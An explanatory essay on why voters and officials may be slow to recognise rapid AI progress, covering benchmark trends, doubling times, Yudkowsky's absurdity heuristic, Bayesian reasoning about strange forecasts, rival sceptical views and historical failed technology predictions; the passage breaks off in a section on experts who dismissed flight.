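# Why voters and officials may be slow to recognise rapid AI progress, and the absurdity heuristic

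## The claim and the terms it depends on

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to transform society within years. Many of them also think AI capabilities may grow faster than voters and officials revise their beliefs about AI, so that any response comes too late to matter much. They give two main reasons. First, the prediction that AI will transform society so soon sounds absurd, and people tend to judge a claim improbable when it resembles nothing familiar, a shortcut known as the absurdity heuristic. Second, officials have a reason to resist the prediction, because accepting it means committing money and political capital to something that colleagues may regard as science fiction.

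Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work. Researchers set different thresholds for AGI, so two forecasts of "AGI" may be about different events.

### How fast the systems are changing

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives one measure of the speed at issue. It introduces a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The tasks are 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, from architecture and product design to video and data analysis. The median project had taken its professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave each brief and its files to AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps on their own. Human evaluators then judged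 whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

The AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives its score on the same index as 41.3%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. In a little over a year, the best result rose from about six projects out of 240 to about 99.

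Better models account for only part of the rise. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, which built the index with Scale AI, put the best score at 15.8% and described a much more generous set-up than before. Agents now had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, a budget of $50 to $150, and a second agent to criticise the first one's drafts. The split between model and tools makes little difference to whether governments can keep up, because they have to deal with whatever the two can do together. The limits of the index matter more. It leaves out work that needs conversation with a client or a team, and at 41.3% the best model still fails on most projects.

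Conclusions drawn from such figures go out of date quickly. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* used the first results to counter inflated claims about AI, reporting that agents fail at 97% of real remote work. That was a fair reading of the data at the time, but about a year later the best model's failure rate was 59%. An official who relied on the article would have had no reason to suspect the change.

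### Doubling time and what "in time" means

A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. A capability with doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a delay of length L. If a capability doubles every six months and a law takes two years to pass, the capability doubles four times in those two years, so the law takes effect on systems 16 times as capable as those that prompted it. People tend to underestimate this kind of growth, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias.

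The two years begin only when somebody starts drafting. If lawmakers first spend a year doubting that anything important has happened, the delay is three years, or six doublings, and the factor rises from 16 to 64.

The six-month rate is illustrative, and measured rates have been both slower and faster. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. In METR's original data, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets METR's revised data as showing roughly tenfold growth a year since 2024, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

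| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years | Growth in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 7 months (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 3.3 times | 11 times | 35 times |
| 6 months (the illustration) | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Even people who track these figures for a living can underestimate how fast they rise. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecaster's prediction that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, which was already somewhat above the long-run trend. Within weeks of that prediction, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours.

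The table is not a forecast. METR had measured human working times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, so its margins of error for recent models are wide. Growth can also reach a limit. Scores on the Remote Labor Index cannot exceed 100%, so a score of 41.3% can double only once more. "16 times as capable" means only that one measured quantity is 16 times as large. A system that handles 16-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks will not necessarily do 16 times as much good or harm. Time horizons also may not apply to other kinds of work. They are based on the assumption that agents do worse on tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index.

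A response to a problem comes in time if the interval from the first convincing sign of the problem to a working response is shorter than the interval from that sign to when the damage becomes hard to undo. The response interval includes the time people take to believe the sign.

Both intervals vary with the policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes that policies on jobs and education can wait for measurable effects, such as displaced workers or changes in wages, provided that governments have already set up the means to respond. It also proposes that measures against dangerous capabilities should follow demonstrations of the capability and not wait for widespread use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that preparation for checks on power and defences against misuse should start earlier still, before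 the capability arrives, because these safeguards can take years to establish and would otherwise come too late.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), an expert on a panel consulted about European policy pointed out that the European Union's AI Act took several years to draft, and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early.

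### Four stages of response

A government that does nothing about a change in AI may have failed at any of four stages: perceiving the change, believing what it implies, giving it priority, and acting.

- Ignorance is a failure to perceive. A legislator last tried a chatbot in 2024 and supposes that its mistakes are still typical.
- Disbelief is a failure to accept the implication. An official knows that the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, and still plans for the next decade of office work as if the number would stay there.
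- Low priority is a failure of ranking. A voter agrees that AI may take many jobs, and votes on the price of food.
- Blocked action comes last. Most members of a parliament want a law on AI and cannot agree on which one.

Low priority is a matter of salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they rank problems or vote. A belief can be widespread and still have almost no salience. Blocked action roughly describes the United States Congress at the end of 2026. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported a growing sense of urgency there but no clear consensus on what a law should contain.

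All four failures produce the same visible result, the absence of a law, so that absence is weak evidence that voters and officials are slow to recognise AI progress. The claim about slow recognition is mainly about failures to perceive and believe. A parliament deadlocked over a danger that all its members acknowledge has a different problem, which better information will do little to solve. Failing to believe something is also only a failure if it is true.

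*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which covers robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, makes a similar division. It distinguishes an observational lag, in which no public data track the change; an institutional lag, in which governments see the change but have institutions poorly suited to it; and a distributive lag, in which wealth concentrates early and adjustment comes late. It does not treat disbelief as a separate stage, although the psychological argument depends on that stage. Its test for when the lag ends is usefully strict, since it requires a response able to address the consequences and does not count public statements or preliminary consultations. It also notes that the lags need not occur in sequence. Governments can also skip stages, as when one restricts chip exports out of rivalry with another country and so acts on AI, whatever its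 members believe about AGI.

### Where the claim came from

The psychological half of the claim goes back to Yudkowsky (2006), *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote it as a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. The chapter applies psychological research on heuristics and biases to how people judge global risks. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that quickly gives a good approximate answer in many cases, and a bias is a systematic error that such a shortcut causes. For instance, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so most guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, when the reverse is true.

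The same habit distorts judgements of danger. Yudkowsky cites research that people living on flood plains tend to treat the floods they have recently experienced as the upper limit of how bad a flood can be. The chapter suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction for the same reason, since humanity has never experienced it. Transformative AI is similar because nobody alive has been through anything like it.

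Yudkowsky also addressed a question sceptics often ask, which is why more people aren't doing something about the danger if it is real. Part of the answer comes from an experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. Of those who sat alone, 75% left to report it. When two other people, secretly working with the experimenters, ignored the smoke, only 10% did. Each person looks to the others for a sign of alarm and sees that they look calm. Officials who wait to see whether other officials are worried may be misled in the same way.

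The chapter is thin evidence about AI and governments, partly because, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, there was no experimental research yet on how people think about risks of human extinction. Applying findings about floods and smoke to extinction is therefore an extrapolation. Yudkowsky also warned that every true idea a person finds uncomfortable will look like some psychological error, so a critic should show that an opponent has the facts wrong before blaming such an error. He was severe with his own side too, dismissing an old forecast of a 90% chance of AI between 2005 and 2025 as "complete gibberish".

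The other half of the claim, about speed, comes from writing on policy. Specialists speak of a "pacing problem", in which technology moves fast and governance slowly. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, quotes Lan Xue of Tsinghua University calling it probably the greatest challenge for practical governance. Most of the experts in *Governing rapid technological change* expected AI to outpace governments' ability to regulate it within a decade, and thought this very undesirable.

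More recent work adds that progress could accelerate if AI systems take over AI research, with each advance speeding up the next. Writers call this an intelligence explosion. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that years of expected progress might then happen in months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists lagging institutions among the effects of this acceleration and traces the point to the philosophers Nick Bostrom (2014) and Toby Ord (2020). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the pace as partly a choice. For example, governments could require tests before release, or start the process earlier so that its fastest phase is easier to manage.

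The pacing problem is the tendency of laws to trail technology. Legislatures could be too slow even if every member believed the most radical forecast, so evidence of this lag doesn't show whether disbelief contributed to it.

### Two rival views

One rival view is that people who dismiss radical forecasts about AI are making no mistake. Predictions of upheaval are common, nobody has time to examine them all, and giving them little weight may be a good rule. Followers of Yudkowsky's work accept much of this. *Seq Rerun Absurdity Heuristic Absurdity Bias*, a discussion page on LessWrong, accepts that absurdity is sometimes a reasonable ground for rejecting an argument, but says it is an error to reject strange-sounding things that have a basis in fact just because they seem absurd. The two sides disagree about whether the evidence about AI is already strong enough to override the rule.

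The other rival view is that societies respond once they can see a threat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards, regulators and professional habits for managing hazards, and that AI could go the same way. But it argues that nobody knows how effective the adaptation will be or when it will happen, given that institutions also suffer from poor information and from incentives to deploy quickly. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* objects to the "law-lag narrative", in which lawmakers always arrive late and need technologists to educate them, because it obscures the part governments played in bringing the technology about.

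These views lead to different predictions. If discounting is reasonable, people who doubted fast AI progress should have forecast it about as well as people who expected it. If concern depends on visibility, concern and legislation should increase after incidents the public can see, and early enough to change what follows. If people are slow to recognise progress, their beliefs should lag behind measured capabilities even when they have seen the measurements, and lag most where the conclusion is strangest or accepting it has the worst consequences for them.

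## When it is reasonable to dismiss a claim as absurd

Whether people are wrong to dismiss forecasts of fast AI progress depends largely on how reliably absurdity indicates that a claim is false. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* discusses this question. It begins with the representativeness heuristic, by which people judge how probable something is from how closely it resembles the typical case. Told about a shy man with a passion for order, they guess that he is a librarian rather than a farmer, and forget how many more farmers there are. Yudkowsky describes the absurdity heuristic as the reverse of this. The less an outcome resembles what a process normally produces, the less probable people think it is, so they judge both an egg that unscrambles itself and a machine that thinks to be improbable.

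Yudkowsky agreed with the economist Robin Hanson that the absurdity heuristic is not automatically a bias. Almost everything people let go of falls, so someone who rejects every report of an object falling upwards will very rarely be wrong. The heuristic fails on the exceptions, and Yudkowsky asked whether anyone can predict them. He identified three circumstances in which the heuristic becomes what he called absurdity bias.

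### Where the shortcut fails

One case in which people should not dismiss a claim as absurd is when they know underlying laws that support it. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg and a cubic metre of helium about 0.17 kg, so a balloon that holds a cubic metre of helium can lift about a kilogram, including its own skin. Anyone who can do this subtraction should expect the balloon to rise, however odd it seems for an object to fall upwards. Yudkowsky thought that people find it hard to take a mere calculation seriously until they see the balloon go up.

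Yudkowsky's historical example is the American radio inventor Lee de Forest, who was accused in 1913 of fraud over shares in the Radio Telephone Company. According to the text Yudkowsky quotes, de Forest had told newspapers that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years, and these "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" had persuaded the public to buy. Two years later, engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris. The accusers had reason to take the prediction seriously, because Guglielmo Marconi's company had been sending telegraph messages across the ocean by radio since 1907. But this example is less clear-cut than the balloon, because an investor could believe in transatlantic speech and still be right to avoid the shares, given how many swindlers also promise wonders to sell stock.

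The same failure can happen with evidence that is less certain than a law. In Yudkowsky's example, studies show that additional spending on health care makes people no healthier, and somebody rejects them because everyone knows that medicine cures. That person has trusted a surface rule over the data. But health economists still argue about what the research shows, so someone who doubts the finding may have noticed a real weakness in the studies, and this is hard for an observer to distinguish from absurdity bias.

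Finally, the surface rules may change over the period in question, and then familiarity is no guide. Yudkowsky thinks this is the usual situation over fifty years or so. He still thinks some things are impossible. None of the 20th-century events that would have seemed absurd in the 19th century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. One reader objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists rescued the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Another complained that Yudkowsky had assumed an answer to the hard question of which surface rules last and for how long. Parliaments, for example, have changed much less since the 1970s than computers, which have changed beyond recognition.

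The balloon example gives little support to forecasts of transformative AI, because no law of physics determines how capable AI systems will be in 2030, and METR's doubling times are trends, which can change. The case that people dismiss AI too readily therefore rests on weaker grounds, namely that they either ignore measurements because of what the measurements seem to imply, or expect work and politics to stay familiar through a period in which both may change.

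Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more strongly to an absurd claim when somebody asks them to rely on it. People shrug at a stranger who reports seeing a little blue man in the street, but they answer much more sharply if the stranger asks for their wallet and promises that a little blue man will bring them a pot of gold in exchange. He offered this as a guess about why people object so fiercely to predictions about technology. If he is right, officials are likely to object more fiercely than most, because people who forecast transformative AI tend to ask them for budgets and laws.

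### Is "absurd" worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky's essay ends with the much stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done worse than saying "I don't know" and spreading belief evenly over the possibilities (maximum entropy).

The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts, allows a test. A forecaster who gave probability p to what in fact happened pays a penalty of −log₂(p). For a yes-or-no claim, "I don't know" means 50%, which costs exactly 1 point whatever happens. Someone who dismisses a claim by giving it 1% pays 0.0145 points if the claim is false and 6.64 points if it is true. If a share f of such claims come true, the average penalty is

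6.64f + 0.0145(1 − f)

which stays below 1 as long as f is less than about 0.149. Dismissal at 1% therefore beats a shrug unless more than about 15% of the dismissed claims come true. Bolder dismissals have a lower threshold.

| Probability given to the claim | Penalty if false | Penalty if true | Share that must come true before "I don't know" does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 27% |
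| 1% | 0.0145 | 6.64 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 9.97 | 10% |
| One in a million | almost 0 | 19.93 | 5% |
| Zero | 0 | infinite | any at all |

These thresholds are generous. Even someone who gives every strange claim a one-in-a-million chance does better than the shrugger, as long as fewer than one in twenty of those claims come true.

One of the essay's readers doubted that strange predictions do nearly that well. The wrongly dismissed claims that come to mind, such as de Forest's, are a highly selected sample, because we remember them for having come true. Another reader quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's observation that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. Suppose that in 1900 some people gave each of a thousand strange predictions a 1% chance, others said "I don't know" to each, and 30 came true. On those 30, the dismissers lose about 199 points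 and the others lose 30. On the whole thousand, the dismissers lose 213 and the others lose 1,000. Popular histories of technology mostly cover the 30 that came true.

Doing better than "I don't know" is a low bar, though, and another reader found a better argument against the dismissers. Suppose one in ten of the claims they dismiss comes true. Someone who gave all ten claims a 1% chance would do better than someone who gave them 10% by a factor of 1.1 on each of the nine false claims, or about 2.4 altogether, but worse by a factor of 10 on the true one. This dismisser still does better than someone who says "I don't know", but worse than anyone with a reasonable sense of how often strange things happen. Answers of 1% and 10% do equally well if about 4% of strange claims come true. Above that rate, 10% is the better answer.

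Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "absurd". It can mean that a claim lacks surface plausibility, which is some evidence against it, or that the claim has practically no chance of being true. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds for people who use the second sense and mean it literally. Anyone who gives a claim a probability of zero and is wrong once incurs an infinite penalty, which no number of correct dismissals can offset. If "absurd" means only that a claim lacks surface plausibility, the conclusion is almost certainly false, because it would imply that the strangeness of a prediction is no evidence at all.

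"I don't know" means a probability of 50% only when there are two possibilities. Somebody faced with a hundred incompatible forecasts of the world in 2050 cannot give each of them 50%. An even spread gives each one 1%, the same probability it would get from someone who dismissed it as absurd. Most detailed scenarios of the future are one of many such alternatives, so a low probability for any one of them is no sign of bias. The broader claim that something very strange will happen deserves a much higher probability.

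### Absurdity as a starting point

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, gives absurdity a more precise job. In terms of odds it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence at hand, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. People often take a prior from a base rate, which is how often claims of a given kind turn out true. Strange claims have a low base rate, so a claim's strangeness should lower its prior.

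Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious investor in 1913 sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that radio will carry speech across the Atlantic within a few years, which is odds of 1 to 999. De Forest announces that it will happen. He would certainly say so if it were true, but he has shares to sell, so suppose there is an 80% chance that he would say so even if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25, so her odds become 1.25 to 999, still a probability of about 0.1%, and she is right to dismiss his claim. Then an engineer with no stake in the company reports hearing a clear voice over a quarter of the distance. If such a report is 50 times as probable when the prediction is true as when it is false, her odds rise to 62.5 to 999, or about 6%. A second, independent test of the same quality raises them to 3,125 to 999, or about 76%.

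Transatlantic speech sounds just as strange at the end of this sequence as at the beginning. An investor who stayed at 0.1% throughout because the idea seemed absurd would be counting the absurdity again with each report, although her prior already accounted for it. This is absurdity bias in Bayesian terms. A prior of exactly zero would also keep her estimate from changing, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from several tests does require the tests to be independent. If the second engineer was only repeating what he had read about the first, his report adds no evidence.

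David Hume made essentially this argument about testimony in the 18th century, in "Of Miracles". He held that nobody should accept testimony for a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event. Testimony makes a claim more probable than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the claim, which are 999 to 1 in the investor's case. The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which Sagan made famous, is a shorter version of the argument. Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can meet this standard together. Three independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000, just enough for the investor.

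Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly, because ice resembled nothing in his experience, and that it rightly took very strong testimony to persuade him. The prince was still wrong, because all of his long and uniform experience came from a warm climate. A reasonable prince and a biased one would have started from the same prior, but only the reasonable one would have become less doubtful as more travellers reported frost.

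### Why staying put can be sensible

Several of the best arguments for discounting radical forecasts are about how badly people estimate likelihood ratios. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has described reading eccentric histories of the ancient world and finding them convincing, then finding the rebuttals just as convincing. He concluded that on a subject he did not know, his feeling of being convinced was very weak evidence, and he called his resulting refusal to be persuaded by argument "epistemic learned helplessness". If false arguments persuade a reader nearly as often as true ones, being persuaded has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the correct response is to stay with the prior. A voter who hears a fluent case that AI will transform society by 2030, and who cannot check any of its steps, is in much the same position.

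Alexander has also defended absurdity as an argument in its own right. A reader had objected to his ridicule of Neom, a Saudi project that he described as including a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. He had given few reasons beyond its silliness. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he replied that if he had calculated that the project would cost ten times its budget, he would have been assuming that Saudi builders cannot build for a tenth of what everybody else pays. He could check that assumption against earlier Saudi projects, but he would then be assuming that the country has no secret construction technology. He argued that every argument eventually rests on a premise whose denial the speaker finds absurd.

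Alexander thinks it is fair, in a conversation, to stop at the first such premise that the audience accepts, but not when the audience is divided. He once read a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals, but the sceptics he found only jeered, which didn't help him learn what was wrong with the studies. By this standard, "that's science fiction" was a good enough answer to forecasts of transformative AI when hardly anyone believed them, but it is a poor one now that informed people disagree about them.

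It is harder to know when to stop trusting a sense of absurdity when thinking alone. Alexander points out that Yudkowsky's three circumstances help only a little, because in all of them someone has already supplied the contrary facts. He offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. People can track how often their predictions come true, and if a third of the things they rate at 1% happen, they are dismissing claims too soon. On the logarithmic score, they would lose an average of 2.2 points per claim, more than twice what they would lose by answering "I don't know". They can also reconsider a claim when someone they trust asks them to, and occasionally investigate something they feel sure about.

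They can also ask why anyone made the claim. They can reject the idea that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058 without giving a reason, because nobody had a reason to suggest that number. But a government said Neom was possible, so a sceptic should explain why that government would put $500 billion into something impossible. Alexander's explanation is that the people at the top are vain and those below them are afraid to disagree. He admits that this comes close to a style of argument he hates, which is explaining what led an opponent into error before showing that the opponent is wrong.

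### Messengers with something to sell

The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, argues that so many companies and researchers say transformative AI is near because the claim attracts money. Firms that train very large models need continual investment in computing, and AI Now calls the promise of AGI central to their sales pitch. It cites a press report that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as the point at which AI can generate $100 billion in profits. It also points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the US government spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI and missed its own targets.

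Critics also discount companies' warnings of catastrophe. AI Now argues that such warnings advertise how powerful the product is, although a company that calls its own product dangerous might seem more credible for speaking against its interest. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, adds that a company loses nothing by talking about superintelligence, because its profits continue if the AI stays under control and no longer matter to anyone if it doesn't. Meanwhile, the company can present itself as responsible without answering for the harm its products do now.

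These are good arguments that the testimony, like de Forest's, has a low likelihood ratio, but they do not show that the forecasts are false. If a company would announce that AGI is near whether or not it was, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leaves the odds roughly unchanged. It would lower the odds only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that companies talk this way more when AGI is far off than when it is close. Hype is a reason to ignore the speaker, though people sometimes treat it as a reason to believe the opposite.

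The discount for a speaker's interests also applies only to claims that listeners have to take on trust. A client can judge whether a finished freelance project is acceptable, no matter who profits from the answer. Organisations other than companies have interests too. Loi and colleagues are also suspicious of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has put $336 million into AI safety research and has its own reasons to think the subject important. AlgorithmWatch and AI Now work on the harms that AI does today, and they benefit when attention moves to those harms.

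### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case for discounting claims of rapid AI progress rests on how slowly new technologies spread, not on anyone's motives. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products with them and spreading those products through the economy each have their own speed limit. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar pattern in generative AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but according to one study it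 was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor openly start from a prior. They assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies to follow the usual patterns "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". Better models hardly count as such evidence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that neither a disappointing release nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because they expect slow effects on society even if capabilities advance rapidly. In Bayesian terms, they think that a jump in a benchmark score is about as probable if AI is a normal technology as if it is not. People who treat each new model's success or failure as evidence about the thesis have therefore misread it.

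Narayanan and Kapoor's position is coherent but hard to test. The evidence that could change it concerns adoption and effects on society, and this evidence comes last, which is a problem for anyone worried about responding in time. They seem aware of this. They plan an early warning system to identify when AI agents cross capability thresholds for large real-world effects, and they accept that such crossings would make their claims much harder to defend. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

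Others reject the prior that AI will resemble earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first, but denies that this puts it in the same class. That reasoning is sound but limited, because a slow start is compatible with either view.

Slow adoption also does not protect against misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this limit in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They place the burden of proof on government action, and argue that restrictions need a stronger justification when they aim to prevent a harm that nobody has demonstrated, fall on people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. One of their precedents is the US government's attempt to restrict encryption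 software because it would help criminals. Court rulings and executive action undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Someone can think a forecast quite probable and still set this high bar for acting on it, or think it improbable and still favour a cheap precaution. People blur the difference between believing a forecast and acting on it when they use "absurd" for both the forecast and the policies it would justify.

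### How much evidence a forecast of transformative AI needs

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) responded directly to the demand for extraordinary evidence. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that three of the main analyses he relied on came from there. He used "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He estimated a more than 10% chance that it would be developed by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

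Karnofsky's first response to such numbers, like many people's, was that they are too wild. He suggests that this response usually reflects an unspoken prior. Somebody who says "my start-up will be the next Google" may have excellent arguments, but nearly all start-ups become nothing like Google. It is useful to state the prior and see how far the evidence has to move it.

For transformative AI there are several candidates. One starts from the number of centuries. Karnofsky thought there was a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important one in some sense. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it will contain tens of millions of centuries, and an average one has less than one chance in ten million of being the most important. He replied that this century is clearly not average. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and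 if people settle the galaxy, they may well start early. If there is a 10% chance that they start within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about one chance in 1,000.

Another candidate uses only the record of past attempts. It extends an old puzzle about how confident to be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only how many times it has risen before. In the simplest version, after N failures and no success, the probability that the next n tries also fail is (N + 1)/(N + n + 1). If each year from 1956, when AI research began in earnest, to 2021 counts as one failed try, the probability of failure over the next 15 years is 66/81, so the chance of success is about 18.5%. The Open Philanthropy report that Karnofsky cites gives a lower central estimate of 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%.

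Bayes' rule then gives the likelihood ratio that would carry each prior to his estimate.

| Starting point | Prior | Estimate in 2021 | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important century, out of tens of millions | 1 in 10 million | 15% to 30% | 1.8 million to 4.3 million |
| Most important century, allowing for how early it is | 1 in 1,000 | 15% to 30% | 180 to 430 |
| Effort so far, success by 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
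| Effort so far, success by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Effort so far, success by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

The evidence required ranges from almost none to a likelihood ratio in the millions, which a forensic DNA match can provide. The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is therefore of little use until someone specifies which class a claim belongs to. The rows also concern different claims. The more consequences a forecaster includes in "transformative AI", the lower the prior should be, and a sceptic's doubt that AI will decide the fate of the galaxy is not in itself a reason to doubt that it will do most office work.

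Karnofsky conceded the most to critics on economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, his forecast implies growth of perhaps 100% a year, and when he wrote, growth in the richest countries showed no sign of speeding up. He called this a reasonable objection and said it made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. He defended later dates by saying that growth accelerated over most of human history and that one projection of this acceleration gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he warned against putting much weight on it. People who fear that voters will be too slow mostly have near dates in mind, so his concession applies to the dates that make their concern urgent.

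He was less impressed by the complaint that AI enthusiasts have always been wrong. According to the history he cites, hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and the boom of the 1980s was more about commercial software, so there were fewer failed predictions than people suppose. The accuracy of technology forecasts in general has to be measured. He also didn't think experts could settle the question, because no field of experts studied it.

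William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the forecast of no change is the strange one and bears the burden of proof. They write that the effective cognitive labour from AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, so business can go on as usual only if the trends behind that growth more or less stop. Loi and colleagues quote them in order to disagree, and call this kind of reasoning technological determinism because it treats as given something that societies can choose. The argument also depends on which trend one extends. The labour available from AI has multiplied every year, while economic growth has barely changed in two centuries, and extending either trend looks like common sense to the person doing it.

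### A rule that is nearly always right

Suppose that only one in a thousand inventions announced as world-changing really is, an assumption that favours the sceptics. An official consults an adviser who always says that the latest invention will not change everything. The adviser is right 99.9% of the time, but he would have said the same about the exception, so his answer has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and the official learns nothing from it. The official goes wrong if he treats the answer as evidence. If he consults two such advisers and assumes that a "no" from each is ten times as probable when nothing is coming, his odds that the invention is world-changing fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000 on no evidence. The advisers' track records are unlikely to reveal the problem soon, because ten inventions in a row will contain no exception 99% of the time, and over that period nobody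 who raised an alarm will have a better record than they do.

Even a more discerning adviser would raise mostly false alarms if only 0.1% of inventions change the world. If the adviser recognises 80% of the world-changing inventions and wrongly flags 5% of the others, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 16. It raises the probability that an invention will change the world from 0.1% to 1.6%, so more than 98 of every 100 alarms are false. A government that acted on all of them would waste a great deal of money, and a public that heard them all would stop listening. Such an alarm justifies a closer look at most. With a prior of 8%, however, the same alarm raises the probability to 58%, and it would be hard to defend an official who ignored it.

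Much of the case for discounting strange forecasts still holds. Such a forecast deserves a low starting probability, and claims from people who profit from it should barely raise that probability. Voters who cannot check the arguments can reasonably keep their current view. Officials who have the measurements, and staff able to check them, do not have that excuse. Yudkowsky's charge applies best to these officials, because their job includes noticing exceptions. Even then it holds in a weaker form than he gave it, since dismissing claims as absurd is usually a better bet than withholding judgment. The two sides still have not agreed on a likelihood ratio for the available evidence. Someone who thinks AI agents would be completing 41.3% of freelance projects by now whether or not society is about to be transformed can accept that score and consistently not change their mind.

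## The record of dismissed and failed technology forecasts

People who expect officials to miss rapid AI progress often point to experts who called a technology impossible shortly before somebody built it. Common examples include the astronomers Simon Newcomb and Richard Woolley, the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the engineer Vannevar Bush. Their reasons were better than the usual quotations suggest, and people at the time could have caught only some of their mistakes.

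### Four experts who said no

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb argued against flying machines mainly on grounds of scale. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. He concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, made by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect.

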